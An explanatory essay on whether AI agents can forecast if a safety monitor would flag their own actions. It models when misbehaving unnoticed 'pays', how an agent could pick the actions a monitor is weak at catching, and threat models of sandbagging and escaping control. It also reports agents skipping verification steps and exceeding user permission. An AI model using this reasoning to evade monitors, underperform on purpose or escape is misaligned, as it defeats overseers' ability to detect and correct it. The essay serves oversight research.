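# Can an AI model predict whether a monitor would catch its own outputs?

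## What it means for a model to predict that it would be caught

AI agents are language models that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, so developers commonly have a second model, called a monitor, check their actions. An agent that could predict which of its actions the monitor would stop could choose to misbehave only when it expected to get away with it. The monitor would then give less protection than its accuracy in ordinary tests suggests.

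Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, describes an everyday case. The agent runs a command to deploy new code to live servers, but a required check fails. The agent, which is only trying to finish the job, retries the command with an option that skips verification. A second model reads the new command before it runs and blocks it because it could affect shared infrastructure. Suppose someone had stopped the agent before the retry and asked it how likely the second model was to block the command. To answer well, the agent would need to know several different things, and most of the relevant research tests only one or two of them at a time.

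### Monitors and their errors

The second model here is a monitor. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reviews a model's actions, outputs or reasoning and flags what looks wrong. A flag is the monitor's decision that an output needs blocking or review, and it can be mistaken. A user who clicks "approve" on each command is a monitor, but language models are now common in the role, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

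Some monitors read only an agent's actions, meaning its commands and final answers. Others read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, and many read both. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared these setups. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the actions, and monitors that saw everything generally did best.

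Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, shows its monitor the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's own prose and the tool outputs. The engineers worried that the agent might otherwise persuade the monitor to allow a command, for instance by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved it. When they put the removed material back, the monitor got worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's wishes. Other monitors read no text at all. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes on a model's activations, its internal numerical states, as the bottom layer of a system that also includes a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent and human responders.

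A monitor's true positive rate is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the auto mode monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%, so its true positive rate was 83%, though the sample was very small. Raising the true positive rate tends to raise the false positive rate too. The monitor's quick first pass, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones.

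Guan and colleagues multiply the true positive rate by the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. They wanted a number that allows fair comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates, which F1, a more common summary of accuracy, does not. For example, a monitor that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs has a product of 0.98 whatever share of the outputs is harmful. Its F1 is 0.99 if half the outputs are harmful, but about 0.17 if one in a thousand is.

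They also stress that such a score depends on both the agent and the monitor. An agent that reports everything faithfully in French is opaque to a monitor that cannot read French. An agent's guess about what will get through is likewise specific to a particular monitor.

### What the agent would have to know

A detection forecast is a model's estimate of the probability that a given monitor would flag a given output of its own. This probability can differ greatly between monitors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, while the automated monitor caught 89% of the same commands. A forecast of 15% would have been close to the testers' rate but far too low for the automated monitor. The testers' rate also fell within a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands blocked early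 on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

To predict whether it would be caught without relying on luck, a model has to know that a monitor exists, what the monitor sees, and how strict it is. The model also has to foresee what it will do and turn all of this into a probability. It can fail at any one of these steps even if it gets the others right.

An agent that doesn't suspect its commands are being read will put the chance of a flag near zero, however well it understands monitors in general. Agents can also make the opposite error. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts a finding by the evaluation group METR that agents in a July 2026 incident believed a scorer would read their transcripts, when there was no scorer. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (2026) investigates under what conditions models can infer that their chain of thought is being monitored.

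Now suppose the deploying agent knows about the monitor but thinks it reads everything. The agent might write a persuasive explanation beside the command, expecting this to help. Auto mode's monitor never receives the explanation, so the agent underestimates its chance of being caught. The monitor's strictness is even harder to guess because it depends partly on local settings. Users can tell auto mode which services to trust and which kinds of action to block, so a command that passes at one company may be blocked at another. A monitor can also misapply a clear rule, and a very good forecaster would have to anticipate this. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

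Monitor-awareness covers both of these kinds of knowledge: knowing or suspecting that a monitor is present, and having some idea of what it sees and how strict it is. (Evaluation awareness, knowing or suspecting that the present situation is a test and not ordinary use, is a different thing, since monitors also watch ordinary use.)

Predicting one's own output is a separate difficulty. If the agent is asked at the start of the job, before any check has failed, it may expect to fix whatever the check finds and so put the chance of a flag at 2%. An hour later, after several failed repairs, it uses the skip option. The agent was right about how the monitor would respond but mispredicted its own behavior. Language models also tend to give different outputs when run twice on the same prompt, so the model usually has to predict a range of possible actions.

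Even a model with all of this can misjudge its chance of being caught. It may correctly predict that skipping checks can lead the monitor to block its output, but estimate the chance at 30% when it is actually 90%.

But a decent forecast does not prove that every step is in place. Nearly any competent monitor flags drastic commands, so a model could predict fairly well from a general sense of what looks dangerous, without specific knowledge of this monitor or of itself.

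How the model acts on its forecast depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. In auto mode, a block has little consequence for the agent. The system tells it to find a safer path, and stops it and turns to the human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. So one agent could try a command despite predicting a 90% chance of a block, while another could predict 5% and hold back because the user never authorised the command. Their choices don't reveal their forecasts, which is a problem for any study that records only behaviour.

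The most concerning models are those that would use a forecast of whether they would be caught to decide when to misbehave. Scheming means pursuing a goal that developers and users do not endorse and hiding this from them. The deploying agent is not scheming, because it is pursuing the user's goal, though by a method the user has not approved.

### Before or after the act, flagged or wrong

The timing of the model's estimate matters. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished two estimates for tasks such as trivia and arithmetic. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, which the model estimates from the question alone. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer, already written, is correct.

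A researcher can ask an agent to predict whether a monitor will flag it either before it starts a task or after it has written a command. The agent's estimate before the task is its in-advance confidence, and it requires the agent to foresee what it will do. If the agent is instead shown its finished command, it no longer has to predict its own output, so it in effect acts as a second monitor predicting the first one's verdict. A model could be good at this and poor at the in-advance version. Both predictions are relevant to safety as long as the command has not yet run, since the agent can still withdraw it.

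Whether a monitor would flag an action is a separate question from whether the action is wrong, because monitors err in both directions. The two are easy to confuse, since many experiments ask models whether they will be right. As an illustration, assume that one action in a thousand is dangerous. At the two error rates for auto mode, the monitor would flag 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in a set of 100,000 and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so more than four flags in five would fall on harmless actions. A model that judged right and wrong perfectly but knew nothing about the monitor would predict none of those 400 flags, and would wrongly expect flags on the 17 dangerous actions that the monitor missed. AISI notes that a monitor it tuned to raise fewer false alarms when looking for cheating may still miss cases, so the counts are lower bounds.

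One practical advantage of forecasting flags is that a test can check the forecasts against the record of what the monitor flagged, without settling whether an action was harmful, which is often disputed. Guan and colleagues found that monitors flagged agents that had attempted sabotage and failed. The test labelled these attempts harmless, so reasonable flags were counted as false positives.

### Three ways to score a forecast

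Suppose an agent forecasts the monitor's decisions on four actions before the monitor makes them. The actions below follow auto mode's default rules, but the forecasts are invented.

| Action | Forecast of a flag | Monitor's decision | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry a deploy, skipping verification | 0.8 | flag | 0.04 |
| Delete old remote branches after a vague request | 0.4 | flag | 0.36 |
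| Push to the session's working branch | 0.5 | no flag | 0.25 |
| Install a package the project already lists | 0.1 | no flag | 0.01 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Four actions are too few to show it. If the agent gave each of ten actions a 30% chance of being flagged and the monitor flagged three, the agent would be well calibrated at that level. If the monitor flagged eight, the agent would have badly underestimated its chance of being caught.

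Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank the cases. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged action got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unflagged one. The table has four such pairs. The agent ranks three correctly and one incorrectly, giving the flagged branch deletion 0.4 and the harmless push 0.5. Its AUROC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

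The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. Here it is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.165. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted 0.5 would score 0.25.

These measures can give very different results. Dividing all four forecasts by ten preserves their ranking, so the AUROC is still 0.75, but the Brier score worsens to about 0.44. A good Brier score can also be misleading when flags are rare. If a monitor flags one action in a hundred, a model that predicts 1% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.01, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its forecasts don't distinguish the actions that will be flagged from the rest.

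### Which evidence bears on which step

Theoretical work assumes that models can predict whether they would be caught and examines how much risk this adds. Whether they can is an empirical question, and the experiments divide roughly by which steps of the prediction they test. Studies in which models forecast their own success or refusal test whether a model can foresee its own output and assign it a sensible probability, but they don't involve a monitor. Comparisons between a model and an equally informed outsider test only the foreseeing, by measuring whether the model predicts its own output better than the outsider does. Experiments that change what a model believes about monitoring test monitor-awareness, but they mostly record what the model does, so the results also depend on its propensities. A model's written reasoning and internal activations can show whether it has a monitor in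 mind at all, and sometimes what it thinks the monitor looks for.

Results from successive models and expert judgement give some evidence of how quickly any of this is changing. Taylor and colleagues already find that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. To test every step together, a researcher would have to ask the model, before it acts, for the probability that it will be caught, and then compare that probability with the monitor's decision.

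## Theory: how the ability to foresee detection changes risk

The risk added by an agent's foresight depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose by misbehaving, and on how much the monitor's performance varies across the actions the agent could take.

### When misbehaving pays

Suppose an agent could copy some customer records that it has no permission to touch. If nobody notices, the agent gains something worth G to it. If the monitor catches it, the agent ends up worse off by L than if it had left the records alone. Call its detection forecast p. The expected value of copying the records is (1 − p) × G − p × L, and leaving them alone is worth zero, so copying pays only if

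p < G / (G + L).

If G is 1 and L is 2, the threshold is 1/3. An agent that forecasts a 30% chance of being flagged goes ahead, and one that forecasts 40% holds back. The choice depends only on the forecast, though the monitor's real accuracy affects what happens afterwards.

The threshold depends heavily on L. In Anthropic's auto mode, a block usually does no more than make the agent try another approach. If L is zero, the threshold is 100%, so any attempt with some chance of success is worth making and the agent has little use for a forecast. If L is 9, the threshold is 10%, and misjudging the risk by a few percentage points can change the decision.

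Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, applied this kind of reasoning to people. In Becker's model, people offend if the expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in some other way. That expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into how much the person values it. Becker's offender keeps the income when caught and pays f, whereas the agent above loses the gain as well as L. Becker's f therefore corresponds to G + L, and the two rules are the same for an offender who cares only about average returns.

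For such an offender, only the product of p and f matters, so society could save money on police by catching few offenders and punishing them very harshly. Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992) found in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension* that this conclusion can fail when people don't know p accurately. It may then be better to spend more on enforcement and punish less. A developer could face the same problem with an agent. Suppose the monitor catches 10% of a certain kind of action, and the developer sets consequences severe enough that L is 10. The threshold is then about 9%, so an agent that knows the true rate is deterred, but one that estimates it at 5% is not.

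The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison for AI in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* An AI goes rogue, seeking power in ways its developers did not intend, only if its best rogue option looks better to it than its best alternative. A later essay in the same series, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, lists what affects how the AI rates the rogue option: how likely it is to succeed, how much the AI wants the power, how much it dislikes the steps along the way, and how much it dislikes what happens if it fails.

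The simple rule leaves out two of these considerations. If the agent subtracts C for taking the steps, whether or not anyone notices, and its best honest alternative is worth A, the threshold becomes (G − C − A) / (G + L). With C at 0.2 and A at 0.3, it drops from 1/3 to 1/6. If C and A together exceed G, the threshold is negative and the agent won't act even if it is certain that nobody is watching, so its skill at forecasting detection makes no difference to safety.

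### Why a monitor's average catch rate can mislead

Suppose the agent has 100 opportunities. The monitor catches 10% of attempts on the 50 low-risk opportunities and 90% on the other 50. G is still 1, L is still 2, and for now, a catch doesn't affect later opportunities. The table compares three agents that follow the threshold rule and differ only in their forecasts.

| Agent | Forecast, low-risk | Forecast, high-risk | Acts | Catches | Unnoticed acts | Net value to the agent |
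|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the average | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells the two kinds apart | 10% | 90% | 50 | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| Wrongly believes the average is 25% | 25% | 25% | 100 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

A developer who tested the monitor on a random sample of these actions would measure a catch rate of 50%. That figure is accurate for the overconfident agent in the bottom row, but far too high for the agent that can tell the two kinds apart. That agent never attempts the actions that the monitor is good at catching, so the monitor catches only 10% of what the agent does.

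Forecasting skill helps the agent here only because the monitor catches some kinds of action more often than others. If the monitor caught every kind half the time, a perfect forecaster would forecast 50% for each one and never act. Two monitors with the same average catch rate can therefore give very different protection against an agent that forecasts well.

Some of this unevenness is predictable in principle. A monitor that applies a fixed rule either flags a given command or doesn't, so for an agent that knew the whole rule, each command's probability of being caught would be 0 or 1. Random checks limit what the agent can foresee. If the developer sent a random 40% of all actions to a reviewer who missed nothing, every action would carry at least a 40% risk, and an agent with a threshold of 1/3 would never act, however good its forecasts were.

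The agent doesn't have to sort its opportunities perfectly. Suppose it labels each one as low-risk or high-risk and gets 80% of the labels right. Of the 50 it labels low-risk, 40 are, and the monitor would catch 26% of attempts on those 50. That is under the threshold, so the agent acts 50 times and the monitor catches it about 13 times. If the agent gets only 70% of the labels right, the monitor would catch 34% of attempts, which is over the threshold, and an agent that knew this would not act at all. The agent therefore goes from 0 acts to 50 at around 71% accuracy. A developer who watched only its behaviour would see no change while its accuracy improved from 50% to 70%.

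Criminologists have a similar problem with police statistics. In *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, Nagin, Solow and Lum model criminal opportunities that differ in the risk of arrest, and assume that offenders take only those below some threshold. In their main example, most opportunities are risky for the offender, and the average risk is 75%. With a threshold of 40%, offenders take 6.4% of the opportunities, and the police make an arrest for 30% of the resulting crimes. If the police then raise the risk above 40% for every opportunity where it was between 30% and 40%, offenders take only 2.7% of the opportunities, so crime falls by more than half. But the arrest rate also falls, to 22.5%, because the remaining crimes are the hardest to solve.

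A monitor's record can be misleading in the same way. In the example with 100 opportunities, raising the catch rate on the high-risk half from 90% to 99% lifts the average to 54.5% but has no effect on the agent that can tell the halves apart. Raising the catch rate on the low-risk half from 10% to 20% doubles the number of catches, but the agent still acts 50 times. Raising it to 35% stops the agent altogether, so the monitor catches nothing.

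*Attack Selection in Agentic AI Control Evaluations Meaningfully Decreases Safety* reports that measured safety falls substantially when the AI agent being tested is allowed to choose when to attack, even though its abilities are unchanged. The paper treats the size of this drop as an upper bound.

### What ranking and calibration each contribute

An agent that forecasts 1% for every low-risk opportunity and 30% for every high-risk one ranks them perfectly, but both forecasts are below the 1/3 threshold, so it acts 100 times and does as badly as the overconfident agent in the table. An agent that forecasts 40% and 95% also ranks them perfectly, but it never acts. The agent that knows only the average is well calibrated, but it never acts either. To profit, an agent needs forecasts that are below the threshold for low-risk opportunities and above it for high-risk ones.

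Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. If the agent that forecasts 1% and 30% learned that its forecasts were much too low, it could move its cutoff to, say, 10% and do as well as a perfect forecaster. But no cutoff helps an agent that gives every opportunity the same forecast. If a few successes are enough, an agent may not need calibration at all, since it can pick the opportunities with its lowest forecasts.

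Ranking matters even more if the first catch ends all further attempts, for instance because the developer shuts the agent down. If every attempt carries the same risk p of being caught, the expected number of unnoticed acts before the first catch is (1 − p) / p, assuming that opportunities don't run out. This is 9 at p = 0.1 and 1 at p = 0.5. Shutdown therefore reduces the overconfident agent's unnoticed acts from 50 to about 1, while the agent that can tell the halves apart still gets about 9, down from 45.

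An agent that expects to be shut down if caught also has reason to be more selective, because it would lose its future opportunities. If these are worth V, the threshold drops to G / (G + L + V). With just four more low-risk opportunities, V is about 2.4 and the threshold falls from 33% to about 18%. An agent with unlimited opportunities and no reason to hurry would wait for the safest one.

### Three quantitative threat models

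In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) modelled how much an AI would benefit from a closely related ability, predicting whether it will succeed at a task before attempting it. They considered three situations, and in each the benefit depends on a different aspect of the forecasts.

In the resource acquisition model, an agent is offered contracts. It earns r if it completes a contract and pays c if it fails, so it should accept when its chance of success is above c / (r + c). This is the threshold rule again, stated in terms of success instead of failure. The other variables are the share of contracts the agent can complete, the share it accepts, and the share of impossible contracts it accepts. If it can complete half the contracts, and r and c are both 1, an agent with perfect self-knowledge earns an average of 0.5 per contract offered, while an agent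 so overconfident that it accepts every contract earns an average of 0.

Barkan and colleagues consider two ways of setting the cutoff. An agent that relies on its own estimates needs them to be calibrated. If someone instead sets the cutoff using the agent's track record, only the order of the estimates matters. So an overconfident agent that is harmless on its own could still be profitable for a human user with records of its performance.

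Barkan and colleagues' second theoretical model concerns sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test. An AI might do this to stay below a score that would trigger restrictions, without scoring so low that it arouses suspicion. The variables are the target score, the AI's estimated chance of answering each question correctly, and the probability that it fails each question on purpose. Suppose it believes it can answer all 100 questions, can really answer only 60, and is aiming for a score of 50. It deliberately fails a random half of the questions and scores about 30. Overconfidence makes it undershoot its target, and getting better at ranking questions by its chance of answering them correctly would not fix this alone. The undershoot disappears if the AI really can answer every question, so Barkan and colleagues recommend including very hard questions in tests that trigger regulation.

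In the model of escaping control, an AI meets a long series of weaknesses in its developer's safeguards and attempts to copy itself out only when it is as confident as it ever gets. If the monitors catch a failed attempt, the developer shuts it down. The outcome depends on the share of weaknesses that it could exploit undetected (f), the share of failed attempts that the monitors catch (d), and how many times likelier the AI is to be fully confident about a weakness it can exploit than about one it can't (R). Their formula can be rearranged to give

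odds of escape = f / (1 − f) × R / d.

Suppose f is 5% and the monitors catch every failed attempt. An AI with no self-knowledge has an R of 1 and a 5% probability of escaping. That probability rises to about 9.5% if R is 2 and about 34% if R is 10. Calibration doesn't matter, because the AI only needs to know which of its chances are best. Halving the share of failed attempts that the monitors catch would raise the odds of escape exactly as much as doubling R.

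Barkan and colleagues point out that an AI would also need to understand the monitors to escape. Their model isolates the AI's knowledge of its own abilities, and they estimated R from ordinary coding tasks with no monitor. The formula shows how much a given amount of foresight would matter, but the estimates of R are weak evidence of how well an AI could foresee detection.

### The argument from inability

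If a model needs skill to choose moments when it won't be caught, a developer could try to show that it lacks that skill. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues make this kind of argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They present a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. They conclude that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming if it were poor enough at either stealth or situational awareness.

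Situational awareness here means that the model understands itself and its circumstances and can use that understanding. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, which includes noticing where oversight is weak. Stealth therefore covers more than a detection forecast, since the model also has to carry out the plan. The argument has four main premises:

- To choose a workable scheme, a model needs at least a basic understanding of its own deployment.
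- Developers will oversee AI agents at least as closely as companies oversee employees, using measures such as code review and security monitoring.
- Oversight of this kind has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers, and AI models are similar enough to people for it to stop them too. A scheming model would therefore need the stealth of someone in about the top 5% of humans.
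- The tests are easy enough that a model which fails them would also fail in a real deployment.

Phuong and colleagues use five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. A scheming model would need both abilities, so they regard the safety case as valid if a model passes fewer than 80% of the tests in either group. The models they tested, all available in 2025, passed fewer than 80% in both groups, but the case applies only to those models and their immediate successors.

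The comparison with employees is probably the weakest premise. Human oversight developed around people, who work slowly and cannot copy themselves, so an AI agent might evade it with less stealth than a person would need. The tests also have problems, several of which Phuong and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the human comparison groups had only five members, so the researchers set the bar at the top half of participants instead of the top 5%. They also took no precautions against sandbagging. The undershooting that Barkan and colleagues describe offers little reassurance, because a model can feign poor stealth by failing outright, without hitting a precise score.

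An agent that cannot avoid detection can still do harm. The overconfident agent in the table completes 50 acts undetected, compared with 45 for the agent that forecasts well. It is less dangerous only if someone responds to the 50 acts that the monitor catches. Even if the first catch leads to a shutdown, the agent has a 50% chance of completing its first act undetected, so it is still dangerous if a single act can do severe damage.

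The argument is much stronger for schemes that need many unnoticed steps. An agent with a 10% risk of being caught at each step has about a 12% chance of completing 20 steps unnoticed. If the risk is 50%, the chance is about one in a million.

### Where the theory may not apply

Real models may not compare expected values, so the exact threshold probably describes few of them well. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested Becker's account on twelve models acting as purchasing assistants. Some largely followed a rule whatever the penalty, while others weighed the costs. Mentioning a small fine could even reduce compliance.

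But selection only requires an agent to act more often when it forecasts a lower risk of detection, not to maximise anything. Suppose an agent acts on half of the low-risk opportunities and a tenth of the high-risk ones. It acts 30 times and the monitor catches it about 7 times, a rate of 23% instead of the average 50%. The average would overstate the protection even if the agent were impulsive or bad at arithmetic.

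A more serious limitation is that agents do much of their harm without predicting whether they will be caught. An agent that skips verification just to finish its job may never consider whether anyone is checking. In the study by Okamoto and colleagues, the models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning for 96% of violations, so they were mostly not trying to hide what they were doing. For careless harm, the average catch rate is roughly the right measure, as long as the developer tests the monitor on the same mix of actions that occurs in real use.

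Careless actions can still cluster where a monitor is weak. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined happened because the monitor misread what the user had permitted, and an agent could easily make the same mistake. The monitor would then miss many of that agent's oversteps, even though the agent had not predicted what the monitor would catch. A researcher who looked only at the catch rate might wrongly conclude that the agent was choosing actions it expected the monitor to miss.

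It is also unclear how an agent would learn to forecast well if it is shut down the first time it is caught. Nagin and colleagues cite studies in which people raised their estimates of the risk after an arrest. An agent that has been shut down can't do this, and the agents still running have never been caught. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent face a monitor that catches half of all attempts, and the developer shuts down each copy the first time it is caught. After three attempts each, about 125 copies would still be running. If they had started by treating every catch rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, they would now estimate the rate at 20%, when it is actually 50%.

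This objection is weaker where agents can get information in other ways. In auto mode, for instance, an agent can learn from a block and carry on. Barkan and colleagues expect that research on models' overconfidence will enter the training data of later models, which might learn to correct for it. Published error rates for monitors could help those models in the same way.

Accurate forecasts can also deter misbehaviour. If the overconfident agent in the table learned that the true average risk of detection was 50%, it would stop acting. If it then learned to tell low-risk opportunities from high-risk ones, it would start again, acting on 50 low-risk opportunities. An agent's misbehaviour can therefore fall and then rise as its forecasts improve, and whether a particular improvement reduces misbehaviour depends on how well the agent could already forecast.

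An agent's ability to foresee detection matters when a developer decides how much to reveal about a monitor. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the problem of deterring speeding drivers to study a similar question about exams, and concluded that the best rules depend on the costs of learning and of monitoring. For monitors, the best policy depends largely on how many actions they can review. Suppose a monitor catches everything it reviews, and an agent will accept a 25% risk of being caught but not a 40% risk. If the monitor can review only 25 of 100 actions, it is better to reveal which 25, because the agent then acts on the other 75 instead of all 100. If the monitor can review 40, secrecy is better, because an agent that has to guess never acts, while one that knows which 40 will be reviewed can safely act on the other 60.

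## Experiments in which models forecast their own success or refusal

In most experiments on models' forecasts about themselves, the model predicts whether it will get a task right. Forecasting success in advance is like forecasting detection, because in both cases the model must foresee what it will do and estimate the probability of the result. The main difference is that detection also depends on how the monitor judges the action.

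Suppose the deploying agent expects, at the start of its job, a 70% chance of repairing whatever the check finds and a 30% chance of skipping the check. If the monitor would flag 2% of such repairs and 90% of such skips, the chance of a flag is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 28%. Experiments on success show how well models can estimate numbers like the 70% and the 30%. The 2% and the 90% describe the monitor's behavior, which has no real equivalent in coding tests because a fixed set of test cases decides whether a program works. *RPRA* (2026) comes closer. It had models predict the score that a language-model judge would give to an answer that did not yet exist, though its purpose was to make models cheaper to run.

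### Single coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments alongside its threat models. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. A model was shown each task, told not to solve it, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. The prompt included a warning that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model then attempted the task separately.

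The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and the newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All overestimated how often they would succeed. Most still did better than chance at giving higher forecasts to the tasks they could solve.

Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by general capability to see whether stronger models forecast better. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend on either measure. However, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

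The experimenters switched off reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task in its hidden chain of thought before giving its forecast. This isolates the model's confidence before it attempts the task, but it probably understates what a deployed agent could do. An agent that reasons can draft a command, consider how a monitor would react to it, and discard it before anything runs.

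### Learning from costly failures

In the second experiment, models could learn from their mistakes. Each model received nine job offers in a row, each for one coding task. For each one, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted job paid $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it didn't, and the model saw the result and its running total before the next offer.

Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks once. Half of all offers were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted everything would break even on average. Because of how the tasks were selected, a model also had less need to know its own particular strengths.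 A general sense of what language models find hard would be enough to sort the offers.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be selective. By the fifth offer, it was accepting about half, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 accepted offers at nearly the same rate throughout and made almost nothing. Profits also rose greatly for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

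These gains came mostly from accepting fewer jobs. AUROC rose only slightly for most models and fell for several smaller ones. A model can earn more without ranking jobs any better. In a made-up example, a model that accepts 90% of the solvable jobs and 70% of the unsolvable ones earns 10 cents per offer. If it becomes stricter and accepts 70% of the solvable jobs and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per offer, even if its ranking of the jobs stays the same.

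An agent that a monitor blocks a few times could improve in the same way, by becoming more cautious without learning anything about which actions the monitor flags. It is less clear whether it would do so unprompted. Models in the experiment received instructions saying that accepting a job and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more careful afterwards. Even with that advice, every model kept predicting success more than half the time.

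### Forecasts partway through long tasks

In the third experiment, models tried to fix bugs in real software, using up to 70 tool calls for each task from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. Barkan and colleagues ran 499 tasks on ten configurations of OpenAI and Claude models, four with reasoning switched on.

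Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked on a task, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve. Only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. They quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, but their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. As they worked, most OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail. Reasoning models were no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

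So asking an agent late in a task doesn't reliably produce a better forecast, even though it has less of its own behaviour left to predict. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found something similar with slightly newer models on 100 harder software tasks. They had a separate copy of the model make the forecasts, and this copy could read the code but not run it.

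| Model | Tasks solved | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the finished patch | Mean forecast after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 77% |

With only 100 tasks, the differences between the two AUROC columns could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task is. Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

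Confidence changed differently in the two studies as the models worked. Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models grew more confident. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which is below its true success rate. It fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop did little to help predict which tasks would succeed. The prompts may explain the difference. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent how likely it was to finish, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the agent's progress, including any signs of confusion.

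Prompt wording also affected forecasts made after the attempt. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy of GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs, its forecasts fell by 11 or 12 points on both good and bad patches. This improved its calibration but not how well it ranked the patches. A developer who measures detection forecasts with a single prompt could therefore get an average that reflects the prompt more than the model.

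### Newer models

No one has repeated all three of Barkan and colleagues' experiments on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but some later studies test parts of the same ability.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On the first benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models (lower is better).

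Stronger models may be less overconfident because they solve more tasks, rather than because they know themselves better. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never did. If models mostly report how easy a task looks, a model that gets better at the tasks will become less overconfident without learning anything about itself. That improvement would not carry over to detection forecasts, because becoming a better programmer doesn't bring the monitor's verdicts closer to what the model expects.

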